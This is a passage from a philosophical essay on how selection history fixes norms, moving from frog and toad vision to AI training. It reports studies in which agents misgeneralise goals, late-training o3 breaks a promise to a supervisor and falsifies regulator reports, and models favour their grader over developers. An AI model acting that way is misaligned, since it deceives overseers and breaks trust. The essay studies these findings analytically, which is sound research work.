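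Neander bases her account mainly on research on toads, which hunt in a similar way. Jörg-Peter Ewert showed toads strips of cardboard and found that they hunted a strip moving lengthwise, as a worm does, but largely ignored the same strip when it moved sideways. Scientists explain this by describing the toad's cells as responding to shape and movement, and Neander thinks a theory of content should match that description. Her theory still allows for error. Toads with damage to a brain region that normally restrains these cells will snap at large moving objects, even a hand. The cells then fire in response to something they do not have the function of responding to.

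| Event | Millikan's verdict on the signal | Neander's verdict on the signal | Does the snap feed the animal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy frog snaps at a fly | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| A healthy frog snaps at a pellet | Mistaken, because the pellet is not food | Correct, because the pellet is small, dark and moving | No |
| A brain-damaged animal snaps at a hand | Mistaken | Mistaken, because the hand is too large | No |

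Neander must also explain why the signal isn't about the pattern of light on the frog's retina, which causes the firing more directly. She answers that the system responds to the object by responding to the light, and not the other way round. A follower of Millikan can ask why we should stop at the object and not go on to food, since frogs got food by snapping at small dark things. Neander replies that nutrition never caused the signal. The dispute is then over whether a state can be about something that explains its usefulness but doesn't help cause it.

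Both sides can agree that the snap fails as a way of getting food. They disagree about whether something inside the frog was false or the frog saw correctly and was unlucky. Fodor's argument therefore still leaves the frog with some norm, but it shows that "selection set the norm" is an incomplete answer until we say which part of the process we are judging, and on what grounds.

### The agent that ran past the coin

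Engineers can recreate the frog's situation on purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin. A program generated new levels so that the agent couldn't memorise them, but during training the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the researchers later moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran to the end of the level, often straight past the coin.

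In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right-hand corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels, so that the two goals sometimes led to different places, made the first agent much more likely to go for the coin.

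The agent's history is in one respect clearer than the frog's. The game's program checked whether the character had touched the coin, and reaching the end of the level earned nothing by itself. Reaching the end was only correlated with what earned the reward, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. By the standard of what earned the reward, then, the agent failed when it ran past the coin, rather than succeeding at something else. This standard is close to Millikan's, and it agrees with what the engineers wanted.

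Someone who follows Neander would ask what the agent's inner states came to respond to during training. If the states that steer the agent respond to the layout of the level rather than the coin, they may have represented the layout correctly. The agent would still have missed the reward, but not because it mistook the end of the level for a coin.

It is harder to say whether the standard the agent fails to meet is its own. Two engineers could train identical agents on identical levels with the same random settings, the first giving points for touching the coin and the second for reaching the end of the level. Because the coin is always at the end during training, both agents would get the same points at the same moments and finish with exactly the same weights. If someone then moved the coin, both would run past it. Judged by what earned its reward, the first agent would have failed and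 the second succeeded.

Millikan can accept this, as she does for other exact duplicates. The difference between the two programs never affected either agent, so it cannot help explain what they do, but we can use it to judge whether each agent did what its training rewarded.

Rewards alone also do not determine which of the available goals an agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how agents generalise. Knowing what stood out to an agent during training therefore helps predict which way it will go when the coin moves. But a feature can stand out without being what earned the reward, so this finding about agents' behaviour does not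 establish what counts as success.

### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. During training, a grader scores the model's answers. If the grader is good, the answers that score well are the ones the developers wanted, so a model that tries to do what its developers want will behave just like one that tries to do whatever the grader rewards.

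Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its developers'. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a disagreement between the two as fact. They did this because models often recognise a test when the prompt simply states the disagreement. In one version, OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies behaved differently, the researchers could see whose preference the model followed.

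The documents had to describe both sides of the disagreement. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and the models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. If a model then started writing the code the grader liked, it might have been trying to please its users.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

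| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

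Højmark and colleagues also used matters of style that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They paired the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with an invented European law. They also paired these other three with one another. With three points of style, six pairings and two directions, this took 36 copies of each of four versions of o3. The measure they used was the difference in log-odds,

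Δ = ln[*r*₁/(1 − *r*₁)] − ln[*r*₂/(1 − *r*₂)],

where *r*₁ is how often a feature appears when the first party prefers it and the second prefers the alternative, and *r*₂ is how often it appears when they swap preferences. A positive value means that the model sides with the first party. Log-odds are useful because a rate that is already near 0 or 100% has little room to move. For comparison, the same formula applied to the broken promises gives about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

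On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favored the grader as training went on, while the differences between the other parties changed much less. The rise was clear in some tests but small and uncertain in others. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

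The CoinRun agent and the late version of o3 went wrong in different ways. The agent ran to something that had never earned reward by itself. The late o3 relied more on what the grader rewards, and its training had depended on the grader's score. Breaking the promise was a failure by the developers' standard, but by the standard of what its training rewarded, the model was arguably pursuing the right thing with false information, since the documents were fiction. A historical account of norms therefore does not automatically support the developers' standard. The developers can still say that the model failed by the standard they had in mind, as an owner can say of a clock, but that standard is then a derived purpose.

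A defender of the developers could reply that they chose the grader to get honest and useful work, so its scores were only a means. This resembles Millikan's reasoning about the frog, in which the signal is for whatever made it worth having. But the defender looks beyond the reward to people's reasons for giving it, as Sellars looked to the rule that parents were trying to teach. Whether the model's behaviour is a mistake depends on which of these histories we choose.

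### Why a trait spreads in training

A theory of how training changes a model could show which traits training favours and why. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced one, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They describe it as a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

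A simple calculation, which is not taken from their framework, shows how a trait can spread. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If training makes the next round of attempts resemble the successful ones, the share that reason about the grader becomes

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 23%.

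After another round it is about 26%. The figures would be the same if reasoning about the grader had no effect and just tended to occur in longer, more careful attempts. Sober would call the first case selection *for* the trait and the second only selection *of* it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to intervene, for example by removing the reasoning about the grader and leaving the rest of the attempt alone.

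*Physics of RL*, a forum post, makes a similar prediction about variety using a toy mathematical model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be for such reasoning to dominate by the end. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. The intuition is that a habit such as always writing a certain kind of code helps only in some environments, while working out what earns a high score helps in nearly all.

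Variety in training therefore reduces the number of norms that a history fits. Moving the coin around eliminates "run to the end", and changing the tasks eliminates many other shortcuts. But variety does not separate pleasing the grader from doing what the developers want, as long as the grader's scores match their wishes. Højmark and colleagues make this point about the usual remedy of training on a wider range of cases. If the grader sometimes errs, the cases where it errs separate the two, but they reward the model for pleasing the grader.

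### What looking inside can add

If behaviour in training fits several goals, researchers can try to find out which of them the system's inner states track. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. They identified eleven channels, sets of numbers inside the network, that track where the cheese is, and could partly control where the agent went by editing them. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Training may therefore have taught it to seek both the cheese and the corner.

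Language models provide similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between training environments that are easier and harder to cheat in. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. A monitor also found signs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

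As with Othello-GPT, such interventions show more than a correlation would. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains that a correlation cannot tell us which of several things a state represents. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture. A correlation cannot identify errors either. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side for a cup, but their brain states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's. Finding out what the rest of the system does with a state narrows the possibilities, since where the person reaches shows where they take the cup to be.

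How much this helps with norms depends on the theory. For Neander, what a system responds to partly determines what it represents, so finding that the frog's cells do not respond to nutrition is evidence against their representing food. She still needs the history to distinguish the responses the cells are supposed to have from those caused by damage. For Millikan, the same finding shows only how the frog finds food, not what the signal must correspond to in order to be useful, so the two would still disagree about the pellet even if they had a complete map of the frog's brain.

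*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) gives an example. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank lets her watch every calculation in the network, but this does not answer her question. It also explains that engineers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same network might have predicted people's favourite films.

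This history also fits two norms. The network learned to give the score that an assessor would have given, and it learned to estimate how risky a loan would be, so far as the assessors were good at their job. Suppose the assessors had marked down people from Lucie's district for no good reason. Her score of 550 could then be an accurate prediction of what an assessor would have given her but a bad estimate of whether she will repay. Engineers might look inside the network and find that her address lowered her score, but they couldn't say that the network had made a mistake until they decided whether it was supposed to match the assessors or judge the risk.
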